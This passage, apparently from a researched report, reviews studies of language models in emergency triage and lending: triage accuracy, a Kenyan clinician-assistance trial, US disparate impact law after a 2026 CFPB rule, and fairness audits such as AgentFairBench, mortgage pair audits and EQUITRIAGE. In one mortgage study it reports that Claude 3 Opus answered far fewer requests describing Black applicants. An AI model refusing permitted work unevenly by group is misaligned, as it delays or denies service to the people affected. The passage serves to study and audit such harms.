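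Every model did worse than it had on completed records. The best reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three clinicians who read the same conversations reached 0.887 to 0.929. The models' predictions clustered in the middle of the scale, which tends to undertriage the sickest patients and overtriage the least sick. This weakens the argument that conversation would fix the errors but doesn't refute it, because the models had to rely on someone else's questions, whereas an agent could ask about whatever was still unclear.

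A forced choice doesn't always produce much undertriage either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot all the relevant facts in a single message and asked for one of four urgency levels. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 16%. They made 786 errors in all, and 97.1% of these were overtriage.

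In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but treated the lack of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. They stated high confidence in all 23 of these answers, so a hospital couldn't have caught the errors by sending only low-confidence cases to a clinician.

### Real messages and trained classifiers

Most of these tests used cases that a clinician, a nurse or a language model wrote up. Basu and colleagues instead used 2,000 messages that patients sent to a care network for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 165 of them described a hazard, such as an obstetric problem or a worsening addiction.

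The researchers compared language models with classifiers, scoring models that sort cases into categories. They trained the classifiers on other messages from the same network. They gave the language models no such training, called them once per message and instructed them to err towards escalation.

| System | Hazards caught | Harmless messages left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
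| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| XGBoost, original threshold | 42.4% | 72.4% |
| XGBoost, higher threshold | 32.7% | 80% |
| Logistic regression, low threshold | 85.5% | 28.2% |

The researchers wanted a system to reach at least 80% on both measures before it worked without a clinician. No system came close, and neither did any of the hundreds of combinations of systems.

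At its original threshold, XGBoost caught more hazards than GPT-5.5 but raised about twice as many false alarms. At the higher threshold, the two caught nearly the same share, and GPT-5.5 still raised fewer false alarms. So the classifiers weren't clearly better at telling hazards from harmless messages, even with the advantage of training. Their practical advantage was that they returned probabilities, so the clinic could lower the threshold to catch more hazards if it accepted more false alarms. The language models in this test returned only a yes or a no.

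This flexibility is less useful than it sounds, because the logistic regression that caught 85.5% of the hazards flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages for a clinician to read. Flagging 729 at random would catch about 73%.

The same models had done far better on 41 messages scripted by physicians, where GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of the hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5%. When the researchers retrieved similar labelled messages and added them to the prompt, both models caught every scripted hazard. On the real messages, retrieval lowered the share of hazards caught to 26.1% for GPT-5.5 and 21.8% for Claude. Retrieval had helped in Hong Kong, but triage nurses wrote those notes. The Medicaid patients wrote more informally than the physicians did, which may be why similar past messages were less useful. A hospital should probably discount any result based on scripted cases.

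There seems to be no published test of a language-model agent against an established triage classifier on the same emergency patients. Basu and colleagues' study comes closest, but it covers text messages to a care network rather than arrivals at an emergency department. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) compared only language models, and found that small ones trained on triage data could match or beat prompted Claude models at choosing the exact ESI level.

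There also seem to be no published triage results for the models released in late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. These models may well do better, but newer models haven't reliably caught more emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer chatbot from each of four model families. The newer chatbot caught a larger share of psychiatric emergencies in two families (by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points), the same share in the third, and a smaller share in the fourth (by 3.6 points).

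### Assistance to clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence on patients' health comes from a trial in which a language model advised clinicians but made no decisions. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. When officers with the tool filled in a patient's record, GPT-4o checked it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

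The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

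An expert panel judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe in 91.8% of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A hospital that relies on a person to correct a triage agent's mistakes would need to check how well that person tells good advice from bad.

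Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but the trial recorded only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, too few to rule out rare harms. It also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or emergency referral on arrival, for whom undertriage is most dangerous.

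## Can disparate impact testing be applied to an agent?

A lending agent or a triage system can have an acceptable overall error rate and still treat one group much worse than another. The standard test for this in scoring models is for lenders to compare outcomes between groups, justify any large gap, and look for another model that performs as well with a smaller gap. The comparison works for almost any decision-maker, but the search for alternatives requires a model that the lender can rerun and refit.

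### The test on a scoring model

Suppose a scoring model approves 60% of a lender's white applicants and 45% of its Hispanic applicants. The ratio of the Hispanic rate to the white rate is 45 / 60 = 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and many lenders use this "four-fifths rule" too. A low ratio means the lender should look further, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debts.

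The lender then needs a business justification. For a scoring model, this is usually evidence that the model predicts default and that each feature contributes to the prediction.

Even a justified model can fail the test if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same business need with a smaller gap. The lender looks for one by refitting the model with different features or settings. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

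| Version | AUC | Hispanic applicants approved | White applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.740 | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Without age of credit file | 0.738 | 49% | 59% | 0.83 |
| With rent payments added | 0.744 | 51% | 60% | 0.85 |
| Without late payments | 0.690 | 54% | 61% | 0.89 |

Adding rent payments improves both the AUC and the ratio, so the lender would struggle to defend the original model. Dropping late payments shrinks the gap further, but the model becomes much worse at predicting default. Dropping the age of the credit file is harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether a difference of 0.002 in AUC matters. A computer can fit and compare hundreds of such models overnight.

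### What changes with an agent

A lender can compare an agent's approval rates across groups using only a list of decisions and each applicant's group, as it could for its loan officers. US lenders generally can't ask about race except on mortgage applications, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The same problem arises with a scoring model.

An agent is harder to test before launch than a scoring model, which can process every old application again and give the same answers each time. An agent can't question last year's applicants, and it may decide differently on a second run. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent an open model three identical requests at the setting meant to remove randomness and got two different decisions.

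Using an agent also makes the lender's business justification vaguer. With a formula, the lender can find the feature that produces the gap and test whether it predicts default. A lender using an agent can test whether the recommendations as a whole predict repayment, but it may not be able to tell which part of the agent's behavior produces the gap, in which case it would have to defend the entire agent as a single practice.

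The search for less discriminatory alternatives is the part of the test that changes most. A lender that rents its language model from a vendor usually can't retrain the model on its own loans. It can change the prompt, the tools, the documents the agent must check, or the version of the model. If the agent returns a probability, the lender can also move the threshold. The lender can calculate the effect of removing a feature from a formula, but the effect of rewording a prompt is hard to predict without running the whole agent again.

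If the lender tries 20 versions of the agent on 2,000 old applications, running each application three times with each version, the search takes 120,000 runs. At $1 a run, it costs $120,000, and the lender may have to repeat it when the vendor replaces the model.

A search can also find improvements that aren't real. Suppose all 20 versions have a true ratio of 0.75, and the lender tests each one on a different sample of 500 applicants per group. The measured ratios would vary by about 0.05 by chance, and the best of the 20 would be about 0.84 on average, so the lender would think it had fixed the problem. Refitting a scoring model carries the same risk, but checking the best version on new applicants is almost free for a scoring model and costs thousands of dollars for an agent.

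Adding an instruction not to discriminate to the prompt may not help much. Morla and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the cases contained realistic detail. The lender also can't tell the agent to approve more Hispanic applicants, because that would be disparate treatment.

However, an agent can do something that refitting can't, which is to gather better evidence about people with thin files, such as rent payments in their bank statements. That evidence could plausibly both narrow the gap and improve the predictions. If so, the agent, or a hybrid that uses one to gather the evidence, might be the less discriminatory alternative to the old scoring model. A hybrid also keeps a formula that the lender can refit.

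### Federal credit law since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex, age and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised disparate impact from 1977 until July 21, 2026, when a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule removing it took effect. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposed rule, and most opposed it.

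CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes from the wording of ECOA that the statute covers only disparate treatment. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under federal employment law and the Fair Housing Act, but both of those laws refer to the effects of an action, and ECOA contains no phrase that does. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race.

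The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* complicates this argument because it also allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no effects language. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

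The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that "on the basis of" is itself effects language. The Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law, and a 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide for applying ECOA. The CFPB replies that *Griggs* used "because of" and "on the basis of" interchangeably, and that a committee report can't add what the statute's text leaves out.

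The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the history when the text doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts found that it does and two assumed so without deciding, though a higher court later vacated one of the two findings on other grounds. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. NCLC notes that a borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but the court would have to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

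The CFPB also objects to disparate impact liability on policy grounds. It worries that lenders will adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that they will avoid new methods whose effects on protected groups they can't predict. When commenters objected that intent is especially hard to prove with AI models, the CFPB answered that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and impair the use of AI to expand credit, and that in any case Congress set the statute's limits.

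Lenders still can't use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait if they designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a group. This rule may give applicants little protection against an agent. Suppose an agent learns from general text to distrust applicants who send money to relatives abroad. Nobody at the lender designed that criterion, and perhaps nobody there knows about it. A lender that found the pattern and kept it would probably be in a weaker legal position, which could give some lenders a reason not to look for such patterns.

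Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the rule contradicts the statute, that the Bureau relied on speculation instead of evidence and skipped required steps, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, has no lawful authority to issue rules. They also point out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

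Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, earn their revenue from this kind of testing. SolasAI sells software that finds and reduces bias in credit models. Both companies allege they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. The first case was still open then, since Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the new one as widening an ongoing battle.

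### Fair housing and state laws

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and other loans secured by a home. It also covers loans to improve or maintain a home, according to NCLC. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but that wouldn't undo *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets the Act itself. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog that supports the Bureau's rule, the rule is likely to have the largest effects on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business credit.

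The translator's $15,000 personal loan therefore falls outside the Fair Housing Act, unless the money is for work on a home, such as a new roof. State law may still apply. Consumer Finance Monitor names New Jersey, Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where officials may pursue lenders over discriminatory effects. A lender that operates nationally will probably have to keep testing for disparate impact, at least for those states.

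New Jersey has gone furthest, adopting a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association claims that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it. It also objects that a challenger can use broad census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that the gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful. No judge had ruled when Romero's article appeared on September 4.

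For agents, the most important complaint may be about the burden of proof. The association says that in housing and home lending the rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. A lender with an 18-feature scoring model can at least document a thorough search. A lender with an agent can show that it searched for an alternative but not that none exists, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. If the challenger has to find the alternative instead, the challenger will struggle, because outsiders usually can't run the lender's agent.

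### Loan leads and triage

The Bureau's rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which matters for lead scoring. Regulation B used to cover "acts or practices" that might put off a reasonable person because of race, sex or another protected trait. It now covers only statements, including images, that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of such a trait. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, explains that decisions about where to advertise will no longer count as discouragement by themselves.

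Under the new wording, a system's ranking of loan prospects is unlikely to count as discouragement if the system never contacts people in certain neighbourhoods, because it makes no statement to them. If an agent also writes or talks to prospects, the ban on discouragement still applies to its messages. NCLC expects more digital redlining, in which lenders choose their online audience in ways that exclude protected groups. Plaintiffs could still challenge deliberate exclusion by race under older civil rights statutes, but they would have to prove intent.

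According to Morla and colleagues, the US has no direct equivalent of the credit rules for triage. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by hospitals that receive federal money, but the CFPB reads a 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Alexander v. Sandoval*, as ruling out disparate impact liability under Title VI. Federal appeals courts disagree about disparate impact claims based on disability. One rejected them under the Rehabilitation Act in 2019, and another allowed them under part of the Americans with Disabilities Act in 2021.

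A 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care comes closest to a testing duty. It required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. An agent that reads whole patient notes would often receive all four. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability wherever possible, so a hospital should check whether the 2024 duty still applies as written.

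### Counterfactual pair audits

A counterfactual pair audit submits the same case twice and changes only a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the agent approves the translator's file under the name Emily Walsh and refuses it under Lakisha Washington, the name may have changed the decision. Researchers have long tested employers this way by sending out matched CVs.

The audit is mostly pointless for a formula that doesn't take the name as an input, but it is more useful for an agent, which sees the name on every document. The audit also doesn't require knowing the race of real applicants or waiting for enough of them to apply.

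A pair audit doesn't test for disparate impact. An agent that refuses everyone whose credit file is less than five years old will refuse Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington alike, so the audit will find no difference, no matter how much the rule harms recent immigrants. The audit is closer to a test for disparate treatment, although a court might not regard a language model's reaction to a name as the lender's intent.

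Swapping the applicant's name can also miss bias caused by other names in the file. In the earlier example of misread income, the name of the translator's client would be the same in both versions, so both would contain the error.

### The correction for six groups

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so auditors expect some difference when they change only the name in a case. They also rerun the case with nothing changed to measure the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary on their own. A difference in answers between names matters only if it is clearly larger than the noise floor.

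With more than two groups, this comparison can suggest a large disparity where none exists. Suppose a model scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its score for the same file varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two runs of that file will differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, or 4.5 points. If the auditor submits the file under six names that have no effect on the score, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average 2.53 standard deviations, or 10.1 points. That is 2.25 times the average difference between two runs.

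The spread grows because each extra score can become the new highest or lowest but can never bring the two closer together. Morla and colleagues give the general formula for the expected spread of k scores:

expected spread = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

F(x) is the probability that a single run scores x or less. The expression in square brackets is the probability that x falls between the lowest and highest of the k scores. Adding this up over all values of x gives the expected distance between those two scores. The figures 1.13 and 2.53 are for normally distributed scores.

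Approvals and refusals have the same problem. If a model refuses a file in 10% of runs regardless of the name on it, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. Six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft of their paper, where they reported a ratio of about 2.4 and called it substantial disparity. They now compare the spread across six names with the spread expected from six runs of an unchanged file. A corrected ratio near 1 means that changing the name adds no visible variation beyond the noise between runs.

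They also use a randomisation test to look for a consistent pattern. For each file, a computer shuffles the six group labels among the six scores, then calculates each group's average across all the files. The researchers repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the gap between the highest and lowest group averages is at least as large as the real one. This can detect a small bias that the ratio misses. If one group always loses one point while the noise is 4 points, the spread within each file barely changes, but the loss shows up in the group's average over many files.

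The four-fifths rule has a similar weakness, because it compares each group's approval rate with the highest rate of any group. With several groups and few applicants, chance alone will push the lowest ratio below 1, and sometimes below 0.8.

### What AgentFairBench found

AgentFairBench contains 48 invented files: 24 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 triage cases. Each file comes in six versions, with names that Americans associate with white, Black or Hispanic men or women. The models returned a yes-or-no decision and a score. For loans, the score was one of five price levels, and for triage, it was one of five urgency levels.

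Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the five test conditions, the model decided directly, decided after extra instructions that only lengthened the prompt, reasoned step by step, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or had the option to request one more piece of information.

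Each condition used a single model call. The debate took place within one answer, and if the output included a request for information, none was provided and the model still had to produce a decision. Despite its name, the benchmark therefore didn't test an agent that takes several steps or uses tools.

The researchers report 34 combinations of model, task and condition. In the 23 where the noise was stable enough to give a usable ratio, the median corrected ratio was 0.88. Six combinations stood out on one of the two tests:

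| Model, task and condition | Corrected ratio | p-value, randomisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, step by step | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, may ask for information | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, debate | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, debate | 0.90 | 0.042 |

(The p-values allow for the fact that the researchers ran 34 tests.)

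In the first two rows, the scores varied more than expected from noise, but no group did consistently better or worse. These two ratios are also unreliable, because Llama often gave identical answers, which left little noise to divide by. In the other four rows, the groups differed consistently, but by too little to widen the spread. White men's names got the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

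White men's names scored lowest, which is the opposite of what such audits usually look for, and the result may not hold up. The randomisation test shows that the groups differ but not which group is truly lowest, and each group had only five names. In another hiring test, Black men's names scored lowest and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was larger, at 4.5 points, though the result narrowly missed significance. The low scores for white men's names did recur in a second batch of 12 job applications that the researchers wrote later, which is modest support for a real effect.

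Only one of the 34 combinations fell below the four-fifths mark. When Sonnet decided directly on job applications, it advanced 50.0% of the files with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each percentage comes from 48 decisions (24 files, two runs each), so the two groups differ by seven decisions.

No lending or triage result was statistically significant in the randomisation test. For Haiku, the lending test would have detected a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations about nine times in ten, but a shift of 0.5 only about half the time. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loan files, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no consistent difference between groups. The triage results are weaker evidence, partly because the models had to make a yes-or-no choice about escalating a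 patient. The clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage assigns a priority and doesn't turn anyone away.

The models also showed no sign of asking for more information about some groups than others. This would be worth measuring in a real lending agent, where an extra question can save or delay an application.

Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest social class. Two of the models that rated the names classified the Hispanic ones as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, so different results for those names could reflect assumptions about immigration. The files were also invented, so a lender can't use the approval ratios to predict what would happen to its own applicants.

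For future audits, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 files with three runs of each version. With six names, that is 648 runs, which would be affordable even for a full agent at $1 a run. Building the test is harder, because the auditor has to put each name on every bank statement and letter, make the credit-file tool return matching records, and script answers to whatever the agent might ask. If the agent asks Emily for a payslip and Lakisha for a tax return, the two cases are no longer the same, but the difference in requests may be the audit's most important finding.

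### Several agents and cheaper audits

A lender that splits the work among several agents can't rely on testing them one at a time. Morla and colleagues cite a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which a group of agents produced bias that couldn't be attributed to any one of them.

In an invented example, a lender uses three agents. One flags applicants with irregular income, another flags missing documents, and the third refuses anyone with both flags and approves everyone else. The first two each flag 30% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, so neither shows a disparity when tested alone. In group A, the two flags are unrelated, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of applicants get both. In group B, the same 30% get both flags, perhaps because freelancers have both problems. The lender therefore approves 91% of group A and 70% of group B, a ratio of 0.77, and would find this disparity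 only by testing the final decisions.

Testing the whole system takes many runs, and every run involves all the agents. Hartmann and colleagues have worked on reducing the number of runs needed for black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Morla and colleagues report that their method reached a given level of accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than stratified sampling, which draws a set number of cases from each group. At best, an audit that needed 20,000 runs with stratified sampling would need 500. That would help most with measuring the gap, including for a regulator or researcher who can't see the lender's prompts. Finding a less discriminatory alternative would still require building other versions of the agent and auditing each one.

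## What fairness audits of language models in lending and triage have found

In counterfactual pair audits of mortgage and triage cases, some researchers found that a language model treated one group much worse, others found hardly any difference, and a few found a difference in the unexpected direction. All the audits in this section tested single answers from a model, not agents that gather evidence over several steps.

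### Mortgage applications that state the applicant's race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, with six versions of each that combined two races with three credit scores. The model was asked whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

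All eight models in the study, which came from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval gaps were less consistent, partly because two Llama models approved at least 99% of applications, leaving almost no refusals to compare. Claude 3 Opus had an approval gap of 9.8 percentage points. It also answered only 74% of requests describing a Black applicant, compared with nearly all of those describing a white applicant. In a working system, the unanswered requests could cause delays for Black applicants.

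A lender wouldn't normally put race in the prompt, so Bowen and colleagues also tried weaker signals with GPT-4 Turbo:

| What differed between the versions | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name typical of Black or white Americans | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with the state's highest or lowest share of Black residents | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.06 points |

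Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, had five open models set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. One version of the prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, another added income, debts and loan details, and a third replaced race with the applicant's university. The table shows how much higher the rates were, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for Black applicants or for graduates of Howard, a historically Black university.

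| Model | Credit score and race | Full profile and race | Full profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Command R went from strongly favouring Black applicants to charging them more when given the full profile. Changing the role in the prompt could also reverse the result. With only a credit score and race, Mistral charged Black applicants 37 basis points less than white applicants when the prompt assigned it the role of a Black loan officer, and 31 more when the role was a white loan officer. With the full profile, it charged Black applicants 7 basis points more in the first role and 14 more in the second. Results from the shortest prompts are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a real application.

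In the university test, the models may have reacted to religion as well as race, because the comparison university was Brigham Young, where nearly all students are Mormon.

### Neighbourhoods in place of race

In their mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues left out the applicant's race and changed the neighbourhood. They took real applications from 2023 that lenders in five states had refused. Each came from a census tract, a small statistical area, where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each application, they looked for a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, then made a second version of the application using that tract's figures.

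This gave 8,373 pairs that differed only in the tract's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. The researchers matched relative income to within 10%. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged both versions in each pair under four prompts, for 267,936 answers.

With the plain prompt, three of the four models refused applications significantly more often when they appeared to come from minority tracts than from white tracts. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, 20.6 points, in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic tracts and 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white tracts. Averaged over the 15 combinations of state and group, the gap was 12.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of it trained on financial text, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

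These are large effects for such a small change, and their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the prompt stated the "tract minority population" as a percentage, which is a much clearer signal than a lender's agent would usually get from an address. The prompt also gave no credit score or savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had little else to use. Since white tracts are usually richer, the closest match may often have had a slightly higher income, which could account for a small part of the gap.

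The choice of applications matters even more, because lenders had refused all of them. The sample therefore contains many weak or borderline cases, where a small signal can change the decision. Lenders refused 7.4% of the comparable applications in the 2022 data that Bowen and colleagues used. If a model had a 12-point gap among that 7.4% and none among everyone else, its gap across all applicants would be about 0.9 points. No one has run this test on the applications that lenders approved, so the overall gap could be higher.

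Agarwal and colleagues didn't test any frontier models. They also used a chat format that most of their models weren't trained on, which may have especially weakened the effect of instructions.

### Different reasons for the same refusal

The models also had to choose from nine standard reasons for each refusal. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in pairs where the model refused both versions, and found differences even in Mistral, whose decisions showed almost no gap. In New York pairs comparing Hispanic and white tracts, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for refusing the Hispanic-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract refusals and 7.7% of the white-tract ones, although these percentages come from fewer than 80 pairs.

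Some of the added reasons had no basis in the application. Collateral appeared as a reason in 39.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals for Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4% of the matching refusals for white tracts, even though the loan-to-value ratios were identical. Credit history appeared more often in the finance-trained model's reasons for Black tracts in Georgia (52.6% against 45.9%), although the prompt contained no credit history.

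The models didn't seem to be copying lenders' habits. The researchers measured the overlap between each model's reasons and the lender's by dividing the number of reasons they shared by the number that either gave. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a finding from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. Lenders do use "Other" more often for applicants of colour, as the models did.

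### How lenders compare

Lenders considering a language model need to know whether it produces larger gaps between groups than their current decisions do. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home purchase loans. This 10.8-point gap isn't comparable with the gap found in a pair audit, because real applicants also differ in their credit scores, debts and savings.

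*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data to account for such differences. Risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals. At least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points came from risks the researchers couldn't observe directly. The race-blind automated systems that assess most US mortgages also approved minority applicants less often. A pair audit would miss this gap, but a test for disparate impact might detect it.

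*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers had worse access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank with the same loan officer, though they paid almost the same price. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending*, which covers banks, credit unions and online lenders from 2018 to 2023, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently received less favourable terms.

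Cook and Kazinnik cite one study that found an interest rate gap of 6.5 basis points between minority and white borrowers after controlling for credit risk, and another that found a gap of about 0.5. Four of their five models produced gaps above 6.5 basis points when given the full profile and stated race, and three did when given the university in place of race.

The most direct comparison is in conference slides with the same title as the earlier paper by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked the model to price 1,000 real loans from 2022 and compared its rates with the lenders', using the borrowers' actual races and credit scores.

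| Who set the rate | Extra interest for Black borrowers with the same credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.03 points (not significant) |
| Language model, race withheld | 0.06 points (not significant) |
| Language model, race stated | 0.43 points |

Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments at similar rates, so the model's higher prices when race was stated don't appear to reflect a difference in risk. When race wasn't stated, the model treated the two groups about as evenly as the lenders had. The sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.1 points in either case. It also included only approved loans, so it can't show which applicants a lender or model would wrongly refuse.

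When tested with names, GPT-4 Turbo showed a 1.3-point gap in approvals, about the size of the unexplained gap among human lenders. A lender that replaced its staff with such a model might therefore leave the disparity roughly unchanged. This comparison is only approximate, because the audits with names and neighbourhoods used different applicants from the studies of lenders.

### Women, men and triage levels

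In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 emergency records from a Boston hospital and made a second version of each, switching the patient's sex and changing the first name but keeping the same symptoms, vital signs and medicines. Five models then assigned an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level to both versions.

The study's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs whose two versions got different levels. A flip can go against either sex, so the researchers also report how many flips made the woman's version less urgent for each one that did this to the man's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, 12.0% of the pairs flipped, and the ratio was 2.15 to 1. The woman's version was therefore less urgent in about 8.2% of the pairs and the man's in 3.8%, a net disadvantage to women of 4.4 points. The same calculation for each model gives these results:

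| Model | Flip rate | Net disadvantage to women | Flip rate with name, sex and age removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Gemini and Nemotron had biases of almost the same size in opposite directions. The small net figures for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

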